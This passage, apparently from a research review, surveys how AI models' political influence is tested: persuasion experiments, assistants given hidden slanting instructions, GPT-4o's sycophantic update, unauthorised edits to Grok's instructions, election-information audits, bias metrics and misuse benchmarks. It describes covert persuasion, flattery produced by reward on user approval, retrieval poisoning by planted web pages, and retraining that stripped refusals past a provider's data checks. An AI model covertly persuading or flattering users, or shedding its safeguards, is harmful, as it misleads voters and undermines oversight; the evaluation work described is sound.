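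The 81.2% figure compares personalised GPT-4 with human opponents who had no personal information, so it combines the effect of personalisation with any advantage GPT-4 already had. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mistakenly cite it as the gain over GPT-4 without personalisation. The estimated gain over non-personalised GPT-4 was 48.7%, with a margin of error from a slight loss to more than a doubling of the odds. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant, but in an *Author Correction* (2026) the team reported a calculation error and said the difference was not significant.

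So the two sets of results conflict much less than they first appeared to. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates with personalised GPT-4 and 150 with the ordinary version, too few to distinguish a small benefit from a large one. They also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. This may have made personalisation more useful, because choosing the right argument matters more when the model can make only one. A model that can list 25 facts will probably include something that suits most people.

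Results from other experiments are similarly mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. But in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an assistant argued against expert advice in a fictional scenario, and the neutral, untailored version persuaded the 407 participants most. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a model on five consecutive days. How close they felt to the model and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated contact than on whether it remembered them. That experiment wasn't about politics, but it suggests that a single-session test with strangers leaves out repeated contact, which matters more than personal data.

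### Assistants with a hidden slant

The persuaders in these experiments had no task other than persuasion. A company or government that wanted to influence the public could instead slightly slant an assistant that people use for other purposes.

In an early test, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). The assistant affected both what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

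Mor Naaman, who worked on that experiment, and his team have since tried the same thing with political questions. Their *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote short essays on issues such as the death penalty or voting rights for felons while a biased program suggested how to finish their sentences. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants' views moved almost half a point towards the program's position on a five-point scale, including those of people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and a warning that the AI could make mistakes did little to prevent the shift.

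A model's slant can also affect users' decisions. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to act as a mayor and divide a city's remaining money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. The participants then discussed the budget with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. The effect was no smaller among participants who recognised the bias.

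A model can have a political slant that nobody added deliberately. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), three models talked to American voters about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and all three consistently favoured Biden. After five exchanges, 24% of the participants who had been neutral leaned towards him. Fisher's team found that even their "neutral" chatbot moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on two topics that liberals tend to support. A tester who uses an ordinary model as the control may therefore miss part of the influence.

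All these experiments made people spend time on a political question. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without that requirement. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it fitted naturally into the conversation. At the end, some of those who had kept the normal assistant had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

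That single conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034. In a vote on the policy, the conversation would have shifted support by about 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion would have shifted it by about one point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The models were persuasive in a separate online experiment on basic income, where a single conversation with DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations and one with Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82. A developer that relied on this kind of test would have reported an effect at least sixteen times larger than hidden instructions produced in daily use.

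Much of the difference arose because the assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income, and it did so in only 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the people with the slanted version hadn't encountered the topic, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it. The arguments were also brief, and the views of people who received them shifted by an estimated 0.07 standard deviations.

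Velez and colleagues probably made persuasion easier than usual by paying people to use the assistant and choosing a policy on which few Americans have firm views. But they also told the assistant to be restrained, and changed only its instructions. A company could train a model to be more persuasive, or slant its answers when users bring up politics themselves. This would be commercially risky, because users found even the restrained version slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Even a small effect could matter, since 20,000 people in Pennsylvania may be enough to change the result of an election, as Naaman told Science News.

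### A flattering update and an altered instruction

Two incidents in the spring of 2025 show how quickly a system can change after its developer has tested and released it.

On Friday 25 April, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

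In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described how the update had passed its checks. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for the kind of answers that got a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and released it. None of OpenAI's release checks specifically tested for sycophancy.

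The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and training had already pushed the model too far towards answers that people like. A better test would have been to ask the model about the same business plan twice, once as a user who is proud of it and once as a user who has doubts, and see whether its verdict changed. Testers could do the same with a claim about immigration. They would need to test the combined update, in long conversations and with memory switched on, since OpenAI found cases in which memory made the flattery worse. The test needs no participants, so a developer can repeat it for every update. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and treat it as a reason to block a release.

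No test of the model would have prevented the other incident. On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers questions publicly on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a reply to a baseball podcast, which had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company didn't name the person but said they had bypassed its normal review of such changes.

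An automatic check of Grok's answers to a few hundred ordinary questions under the new instructions would have exposed the problem at once. But a person who can bypass the review can perhaps bypass the check too, so somebody also has to test the live product, preferably somebody who can't edit its instructions. In this case X's users found the problem within hours, because the answers were absurd and, unlike most conversations with AI, public.

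xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, review changes more strictly and monitor the chatbot around the clock, as Matt Gonzales reported for eWeek. Publishing the instructions helps only if the published version is the one in use. When Grok produced antisemitic posts that July, xAI blamed a passage in its instructions that, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, did not appear in the history it had published.

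### Who can test what

Testing the bare model makes most sense for tendencies that later products are likely to inherit, such as flattery or a default slant. *IssueBench* (2025) provides nearly 2.5 million realistic writing requests on 212 political issues, and a developer could run a sample of them before each update. Outsiders can do the same with any model they can access, but before release, usually only evaluators invited by the developer have access.

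For a limit on harmful manipulation, it is more relevant to test the model at its most persuasive, with the best instructions, further training and a judge. The developer of a closed model is best placed to do this. Hackenburg and colleagues could retrain only the open models and had to use the commercial ones largely as they were, so outside evaluators need special access to do better. Anyone can run the test on an open-weight model after release, including people who intend to use the resulting model, so the developer should run it first. If it can't, it should at least leave a generous margin below the limit, because the combined settings in the British experiments were 69% more persuasive than the average setting, and the researchers think a better judge could have added more.

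Tests of the finished product can show how often persuasive content reaches people. The company can run them most easily because it has the users and the records of their conversations, whereas Velez's team had to build an assistant. An eight-week experiment is longer than the Code of Practice's 20 business days, but a company could run one on the current version while it develops the next.

Outsiders can still test a product once it is public, and they need to do so repeatedly. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that the way assistants handle political topics changes between versions, with no external check. If an assistant raises a topic in 3.4% of conversations, an auditor who starts 100 typical conversations has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. But a passing remark about basic income doesn't look suspicious on its own. To recognise it as a change, the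 auditor needs a record of how the assistant answered the same questions before, so they must start collecting answers before anyone suspects a problem.

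## Audits of election information and political balance

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 89.5% of users' political requests to AI assistants are for practical help with finding information, writing or processing documents. An assistant can therefore harm an election without persuading anybody, for example by giving voters the wrong registration deadline.

Researchers use audits to look for mistakes in the election information that AI systems give. They choose questions that voters might ask, put them to several systems, have qualified people grade the answers, and compare the results. An audit needs no study participants, so a developer can run one before every release. Audits are difficult because the right answers differ from county to county and change between elections, and because the product around the model also affects what a voter sees.

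### Five models and forty experts

*Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) describes one of the first public tests of this kind. In January 2024, Angwin, Nelson and Palta brought together more than 40 people, including state and local election officials, journalists and AI researchers. The group wrote 26 questions, and a program sent each one to GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral, for a total of 130 answers. Teams of two to six then voted on whether each answer was inaccurate, harmful, incomplete or biased.

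A majority of the team judged 51% of the answers inaccurate, 40% harmful, 39% incomplete and 13% biased. About one in five of GPT-4's answers was inaccurate, compared with nearly half of Claude's and more than 60% of those from each of the other three models. Each model gave only 26 answers, so the percentages for individual models have margins of error of up to 19 points. The test could therefore show that GPT-4 did best but not how the others ranked.

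All five models gave wrong answers about how to register to vote in Nevada. The state has allowed people to register on the day they vote since 2019, but four of the models gave deadlines weeks before election day. Nevada's secretary of state, one of the graders, said that someone who relied on a chatbot close to election day "would have never voted". When asked where to vote in a mostly Black part of Philadelphia, Gemini answered that no voting precinct existed with that zip code. The graders unanimously rated this answer harmful.

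Officials had a clear advantage as graders because they know which mistakes make people lose their vote. But when they rated an answer "harmful," they were predicting what voters would do, and nobody followed any voters to check. The experts also disagreed fairly often. A majority rated 51% of the answers inaccurate, while 63% were rated inaccurate by at least one expert.

### Testing the model or the product

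Angwin and colleagues queried the models through developer interfaces (APIs), which programmers use to build a model into their own software. Meta's spokesman said this made the analysis "meaningless", because Llama 2 is a model for developers. When Meta put the same questions to Meta AI, its product for the public, most answers directed people to state election authorities. Google also said its chatbot might behave differently. Anthropic had just announced a pop-up that would send voters to a nonpartisan website, and said it wouldn't appear through the API.

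The companies were right that the test was of models, while voters mostly use systems, so the 51% doesn't measure the share of voters who got a wrong answer. But "meaningless" is too strong, because other companies build products through the same interfaces, and Angwin and colleagues name two public chatbot services that used Llama 2 at the time. Meta's guide for those developers didn't mention elections. A pop-up also leaves the wrong answer on the screen, and helps only the voters who click on it.

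De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) later tested Meta's public chatbot for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. They typed their questions in by hand because Meta offered no comparable API. In English, the chatbot gave complete and accurate answers to 61% of practical questions, the lowest score of the six systems they tested. They queried the other five through an API, so the comparison isn't exact, but the problem clearly persisted in the real product. Only a test of the finished product can show whether its search tool, pop-ups and instructions correct the model's mistakes.

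### Audits of 2025 and 2026

De la Fuente and colleagues collected 2,400 answers in June 2026. They wrote 15 practical questions and five leading ones for each of ten US states, and asked them all in English and Spanish with web search on. Before grading, they compiled a full answer to each practical question from official sources. An AI model then flagged possible mistakes, and seven analysts made the decisions.

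In English, 71% of the practical answers were accurate and complete, 16% left out something a voter might need, and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 89% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark all scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered 150 such questions, so the gap between the top two and the other four is real, but the order among those four could be chance. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes and lawsuits, so the results would probably have been better in a typical state.

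Other audits reached very different figures. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Kevin Greene of Princeton found answers about eligibility and the time, place and manner of voting to be accurate 92 to 95% of the time. Researchers at Forum AI say in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. States United, a US democracy group, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries twice for *AI and Elections* (2026), and found errors in 7 to 8% of answers the first time and in none the second.

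The largest international audit was *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters, published in October 2025. Journalists graded answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for accuracy, sourcing, sufficient context and separation of opinion from fact. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, the journalists worked for 22 organisations in 18 countries, and they tested the free consumer versions in 14 languages.

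| Audit | Answers | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angwin and colleagues, January 2024 | 130 | Most graders called it inaccurate | 51% |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | 2,709 | Any significant problem | 45% |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | 2,709 | Major accuracy problem | 20% |
| States United, autumn 2025 | 497 | Verifiable factual error | 7–8% |
| States United, early 2026 | 402 | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
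| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | 900 (English) | Outdated or wrong | 12% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | 900 (English) | Incomplete, outdated or wrong | 29% |

Some of the improvement in the table is probably real, but much of the variation comes from what the graders counted. Forum AI's figure rises from 36% to 90% if an answer also fails for bias or a poor choice of sources. According to Library Learning Space, Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers in the EBU study, largely because of its sourcing. Eight months later, a newer Gemini came second among the six systems in de la Fuente's audit, which didn't mark answers down for their sources.

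The 0% should be read with particular care because, partway through the second round, Google stopped writing summaries for many election questions and showed only a list of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, which contain no statements that could be wrong. The written answers also left out information. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates 89% of the time, and it mentioned the state's official election website in only 39% of all its answers.

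Results also depend on how broad the questions are. Utah asks people who vote by mail to write four digits of an identification number on the ballot envelope, but officials can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 4 of 36 did. A developer who tests a model with questions about individual rules will therefore overestimate how well it serves voters who don't know which rule to ask about. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models can also become less accurate when instructed to persuade.

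Audits also cover some voters and some subjects better than others. In 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) tested five chatbots on questions about voting with a disability and concluded that the chatbots were likely to spread misinformation that could keep people from voting. CDT's work on the 2026 midterms focuses on the officials who have to deal with the mistakes. Bode and Groome report that Isabel Linzer of CDT described a sizeable communication gap between AI companies and election officials. They also report that, according to survey data Lia Merivaki presented, the officials' main worry is the accuracy of AI-generated election information.

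People also ask AI systems about civic matters other than elections, such as taxes, courts and public services. De la Fuente and colleagues expect models to do worse on less visible procedures, since officials and journalists publish much less about them. A good score on election questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will correctly explain how to appeal a benefits decision.

### Why the answers change after release

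Some answers were wrong because the law had changed. Arizona used to give voters five business days after an election to confirm a signature that officials couldn't verify. For elections from 2024 to 2026, voters have five calendar days. Five of the six systems gave the old deadline, and a voter who waited until then in November 2026 would be two days late. In 2024, Minnesota changed its rule on who may witness an absentee ballot, and many answers still described the old rule.

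Any developer that checked its model against current law in early 2026 could have found these mistakes, because the changes were two years old by the time of the audit. A test before release can't cover changes that come afterwards. Arizona moved its primary from August to July early in 2026, and Muse Spark still gave the August date in June. A developer can at least check whether the model looks things up when it should. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 95% of more than 600 test questions about the midterms.

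Searching helps models answer election questions, but it doesn't ensure that their answers are complete and accurate. In de la Fuente's audit, only a third of the practical answers without citations were complete, which suggests that models do badly when they rely on memory. But Sonnet 4.6 gave complete and accurate answers to just 64% of the English questions. It may search less often through an API than in Anthropic's tests, or it may find the right page and miss an exception further down. The number of searches doesn't show which explanation is right, so a tester has to grade the answers too.

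Companies also change the product without releasing a new model, as Google did when it switched from summaries to links. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT had begun drawing on data from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting rules with state and local officials, by 20 October, two weeks before the midterms. This presumably improved ChatGPT's answers, but neither a pre-release test nor the June audit could have measured by how much.

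An assistant's answer can also depend on what it knows about the user. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) built an open test environment for changing one part of an AI agent while keeping the rest fixed. In 3,000 trials, he gave six models questions about the midterms and the same search results each time, but varied a short stored note about the user. When the note recorded a preference for a particular publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. When it recorded distrust of mainstream media, the sources shifted to the right politically, and the models cited sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories 6.3 percentage points more often.

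Nearly all the accuracy audits use fresh sessions with no memory, so they miss this effect. The only partial exception is States United's audit. It included a Google account with a history of election-sceptic browsing, but every response to that account was a list of links. Hagar's method shows that developers can test for the effect before release by using invented notes about invented users, but they can't know in advance which notes real users' assistants will have stored.

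#### Languages and countries

De la Fuente and colleagues found that the share of complete and accurate answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. All six systems did worse in Spanish, though GPT-5.5 lost only 7 points. About two thirds of the decline came from answers that had the main fact right but left out a deadline, an exception or an accepted form of identification. On the simple question of whether one can vote by mail in a given state, only 42% of the Spanish answers were complete, compared with 77% in English. Greene's audit also found lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese.

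The American rules are the same in both languages, so this gap lies in the model or its search tool. A developer can measure it before release by translating its test questions, and could fix its Spanish answers about Minnesota fairly quickly. Differences between countries are harder to deal with because the information itself differs, and a developer can't create independent reporting where it is missing. In *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Friedman (2026) warns about pro-government content in models' answers in local languages. He expects cuts to broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia to make this worse by leaving models less independent reporting to learn from.

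#### Planted web content

Propagandists without access to a model may still be able to influence its answers by planting false claims in the text it draws on. This works best in a *data void*, a subject on which reliable sources have published little. Suppose somebody invents a scandal about a candidate for county clerk and puts it on two hundred websites. When a voter asks an assistant about the candidate, most of the pages it finds on the web repeat the story. Lawfare describes deliberate attempts of this kind, known as LLM grooming, and cites the Pravda network, a set of Kremlin-backed sites. The company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots with false claims from those sites. The Alan Turing Institute also lists data-poisoning attacks on chatbots among the threats to elections in 2025.

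So far, the evidence from American voting questions is reassuring. De la Fuente and colleagues found no sign of successful manipulation in the sources that models cited. For practical questions, 60% of citations were to government sites and about a quarter to civic nonprofits. When asked leading questions containing false claims about election fraud, the models rejected the claims in 91% of English answers and supported them in about 1%. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, also tested six chatbots, and Bode and Groome describe the chatbots' rejection of conspiracy theories as promising.

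But these tests mostly used famous claims that journalists had debunked many times. The systems did worse on vaguer or less familiar claims. Five of the six failed to refute the claim in a question about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. The invented story about the county clerk would be even harder to refute, since nobody would have checked it yet.

Developers can't test a model on propaganda that doesn't exist yet, but they can test how susceptible the model is to such content. A tester could control the search tool, as Hagar did, and add one false page to ten reliable ones, then five false pages, then nine. The result would show how much planted material it takes to change the model's answer. Whether anyone will plant that much depends on the electoral race and on who wants to influence it.

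### Measuring political balance

An election official can confirm whether a registration deadline is right, but developers have written their own definitions of political balance because no official can say what a balanced answer about abortion or immigration would be.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, and asks about each from five positions that range from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. A second AI model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

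- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI found little bias in its models' answers to calm questions and moderate bias in their answers to angry ones. Angry liberal questions had a stronger effect than angry conservative ones. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than the company's earlier models.

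OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations, and estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses would be higher. If one response in twenty were political, up to one in 500 political responses would be biased. That is still low, but the test left out web search, and Hagar's results suggest that a slant can appear in the choice of sources.

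Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of opposite requests, such as essays defending the Democrats' and the Republicans' health policies. An AI grader checks whether the model put equal effort and evidence into both answers. It separately records whether each answer acknowledges the other side and whether the model refused. Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their makers' standing instructions but GPT-5 and Gemini without them, and it says such instructions can appreciably affect the results. Newer Claude models scored 95% and 96% in April 2026.

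Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, which may have favoured Anthropic's own models. Anthropic repeated part of the work with GPT-5 as the grader, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, more often than human graders agreed with one another (85%). According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed although one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, which came last, so its score depends partly on whether such an answer counts as bias.

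The two companies' definitions can also conflict. A model that writes a furious essay against immigration for one user and an equally furious one in favour for another would do well on Anthropic's main measure, because it treats both sides alike. Under OpenAI's rules, it might lose points for amplifying each user's position. Which definition is better for public debate is itself a political question, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias or consensus on how to measure it.

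Independent findings on political balance are inconclusive. Experiments described earlier found that models favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump and that even a "neutral" chatbot moved people in a liberal direction, and several older studies found a progressive or libertarian lean. But in a British survey of people who had used chatbots for political information, 62% thought them neutral, and those who did see a bias disagreed about its direction. The researcher Thilo Hagendorff, quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias*, argues that researchers who treat a left-leaning tendency as a problem are arguing against alignment, since developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. That would follow only if those three aims favour the left, which many conservatives would dispute.

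Balance can also conflict with accuracy. In the 2024 test, Claude called allegations of voter fraud in Georgia "a complex political issue", which Angwin and colleagues judged misleading because several official reviews had upheld the result. A grader who rewarded models for presenting both sides might have approved of that answer. Developers therefore have to decide which disputes have a factual answer before they can score responses for balance, and people also disagree about which disputes those are.

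An American executive order of July 2025 aims to keep "woke" AI out of government, but it hasn't been clear how companies could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). Until "woke" has a standard definition, a government can reject a model that scores well on its developer's own published test.

### What people learn from the answers

Evaluators can measure the marginal risk only by comparing a model with what people would otherwise use, which is mostly a search engine. The model's error rate alone doesn't show whether voters end up worse informed, because they might have found equally wrong information elsewhere.

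In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues compared the effects of chatbots and search engines on political knowledge. They first surveyed 2,499 people in the days after the 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. Then they asked 1,147 people how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, then rated the statements again.

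Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, and the difference between the groups fell within a range the researchers had defined in advance as negligible. The chatbot users finished slightly sooner, in about 18 minutes instead of 20. In a further experiment with 1,711 people, secretly instructing the chatbot to flatter the user or argue for one side had no detectable effect on what people believed. In the United States, Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* compared ChatGPT with Google on crime rates and vaccine safety and similarly found no substantive difference in how much people learned.

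This is good evidence against the idea that chatbots generally make people believe falsehoods about politics. It can be reconciled with the audits because models have plenty of reliable training material on immigration and climate change, which newspapers, agencies and scientists have written about for decades, whereas Arizona's signature deadline appears on a few pages, some of them out of date. Nobody in these experiments had to find out how to vote, and the British participants had set out to research a question, which may have made them more careful than somebody who asks in passing. The models in that study were also older and relied mostly on their training data.

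Friedman cites a less encouraging result, in which using a language model cut the share of people willing to answer "I don't know" to a question from 44% to 3% and raised their confidence from 40% to 76%, while their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. The model must have misled many of them. Together, the two sets of results suggest that the concern should be unchecked trust rather than average knowledge. People may stop checking a chatbot that is right about most subjects, and then be more exposed on the few where it is wrong. For voters, those could well include local voting rules.

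Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a planned experiment that would help close the gap between these studies and the audits. It would test whether VoteMate, a nonpartisan assistant that works from a voter's own ballot, gives people the knowledge they need to fill it in, and compare VoteMate with general-purpose models for accuracy and neutrality.

### Whether answers narrow the range of views

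A search engine lists pages by different people, while a chatbot writes one fluent answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* mentions the common worry that this will narrow voters' perspectives. The evidence on whether it does is mostly indirect.

Luettgau and colleagues found that researching a topic moved people's opinions in a progressive direction by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine, and neither made them more likely to switch sides. That counts against the strongest version of the worry. But these results are averages of how much people agreed with given statements, and the average could be the same for a group who all heard the same three arguments as for a group who each heard different ones.

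Tests of the answers themselves give some reason for concern. In Anthropic's evaluation, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses, the highest rate of any model tested. Many of the requests were for one-sided essays, though, so a low rate partly reflects what the user wanted. Models also differ widely in their use of sources. For the same practical questions, GPT-5.5 gave 867 citations, 95% of them to government sites, while Gemini gave 2,648 to a much broader mix. One official page is ideal for a question about where to vote, but a model that relied so heavily on government sources would leave out most of the debate about whether to raise the minimum wage.

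Hagar's experiment comes closest to showing how narrowing could happen, since a single remembered preference made the same publisher appear in many more answers. Newspaper readers know they have chosen a favourite, but an assistant may act on a remark its user made months ago and has forgotten.

To measure narrowing directly, researchers could ask people to look into a policy with a chatbot or a search engine and then list every argument they remember on either side. They would count the arguments each person lists and the different arguments listed by the whole group. A developer could run this test with a few hundred people before release. The effect on a country would also depend on how many people use chatbots this way. Bode and Groome report that only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center in October 2026 that they had used a chatbot for information about that year's election.

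## Automated tests of political misuse and of help in concentrating power

Audits of election information check whether an AI model harms voters who ask honest questions. Other tests check whether a model helps people who want to misuse it, such as an official who asks for a plan to spy on the opposition.

These tests need no human participants. Researchers write prompts and send them to a model. A grader, often another AI model, marks each reply as a refusal or as help, and the researchers report the percentage marked as help. That percentage depends heavily on which prompts the researchers chose and how reliably the grader recognises harmful help.

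### Surveillance, manipulation and propaganda

Most safety tests of this kind cover ordinary crimes, such as fraud and terrorism. *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) instead contains 585 prompts about the harm that governments and political movements do. The prompts refer to 34 countries and fall into seven categories: censorship, historical revisionism, human rights violations, political manipulation, propaganda, surveillance and war crimes. They include requests for a plan to infiltrate and sabotage a rival party, and for fake online personas that can join political groups and monitor them. About a quarter refer to past regimes or events, and a fifth are requests for the model's opinion.

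The researchers first sent the prompts to eight models without trying to trick them. These are the percentages of requests that each model fulfilled, according to one of the two automatic graders:

| Model | Political manipulation | Propaganda | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49 | 59 | 36 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15 | 22 | 31 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 12 | 31 | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12 | 16 | 36 |
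| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 26 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 18 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 20 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

GPT-4o helped with 2 of the 81 requests for political manipulation but with 15 of the 74 for propaganda. Perhaps a request for a poster campaign looks more like ordinary writing than a request to sabotage a party does. Most models did worst on historical revisionism, where even GPT-4o complied 28% of the time.

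The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure for Mistral 7B, 97–98% in three categories. Without any attack, its rates in those categories were 49–63%, so the higher figure presumably comes from the experiments in which the researchers retrained five open-weight models on harmful examples. After retraining, nearly all of the models complied with more than 90% of the requests. When the researchers traced the retrained Llama model's replies back to its training examples, the most influential one was a guide to starting a conspiracy movement, but several others described ordinary crimes. So a person may be able to remove a model's political refusals without political training material. For an open-weight model, a refusal rate measured before release mainly shows how the model will respond to casual users.

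Models can also comply without giving useful help. A small model's plan for infiltrating a political party, for example, may have little practical value. The researchers found that models complied most with prompts about Latin America, the United States and Britain. But the whole set of prompts mentions places only 169 times, including 20 mentions of the United States, which is too few to compare countries reliably.

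A more serious limitation is that Pandey and colleagues deliberately left out requests that could be either innocent or malicious. That makes the replies easier to grade, but much political abuse would probably begin with such requests. For example, a consultant who asks for a text message about long queues at polling stations might be trying to discourage people from voting or to help them plan their day.

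### Attempts to persuade

Experiments with people measure how well a model persuades, but researchers can't ethically use them to test whether it would recruit someone for a terrorist group. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *It's the Thought that Counts* by measuring only whether the model tries to persuade. Several of them work at FAR.AI, the nonprofit that is helping the EU's AI Office with red teaming for manipulation.

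One test used 600 statements in six categories, from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and plainly evil acts. It told one model to persuade a user of a statement, and GPT-4o played the user, who started out doubtful. Another copy of GPT-4o judged whether each of the persuader's messages was an attempt to persuade, and a separate grader looked for refusals.

Every model argued for all the harmless statements. On the worst topics, which included mass murder and human trafficking, GPT-4o attempted persuasion in 59 of 100 cases, yet it refused every request for direct help with the same 100 acts. Its safety training apparently covered requests for help with these acts but not requests to persuade someone to commit them. A developer that tested only direct requests for help would have missed the attempts at persuasion.

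Kowal and colleagues also retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's retraining service for customers, getting past the company's checks on training data. Refusal rates on the worst topics, which had ranged from 9% to 39%, fell to at most 2%. So developers of closed models need to test what customers can do with any retraining service they offer.

The results are harder to interpret for democratic risk. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused to argue for some of the politically controversial statements. But arguing for a controversial policy is ordinary politics, so more refusals of this kind wouldn't necessarily make a model safer. Refusing to promote a conspiracy theory about a stolen election would be better evidence of safety.

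The grader agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 84% of a sample that included many difficult cases. When it rated how hard a model was trying on a 100-point scale, it did no better than chance and kept choosing numbers such as 85. This test can therefore show that a model will argue for something, but not how good the argument is.

### Attitudes to authoritarian rule

A model might also favour authoritarian government without anyone asking it to. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, looked for this in eight models, in English and Mandarin. They used three tests:

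- **Values:** the models rated their agreement with the 30 statements of the F-scale, a questionnaire from 1950 about authoritarian attitudes, from 1 to 6.
- **Leaders:** they answered 39 questions, adapted from opinion polls, about the leader of each of 197 countries.
- **Role models:** they named role models for 222 nationalities.

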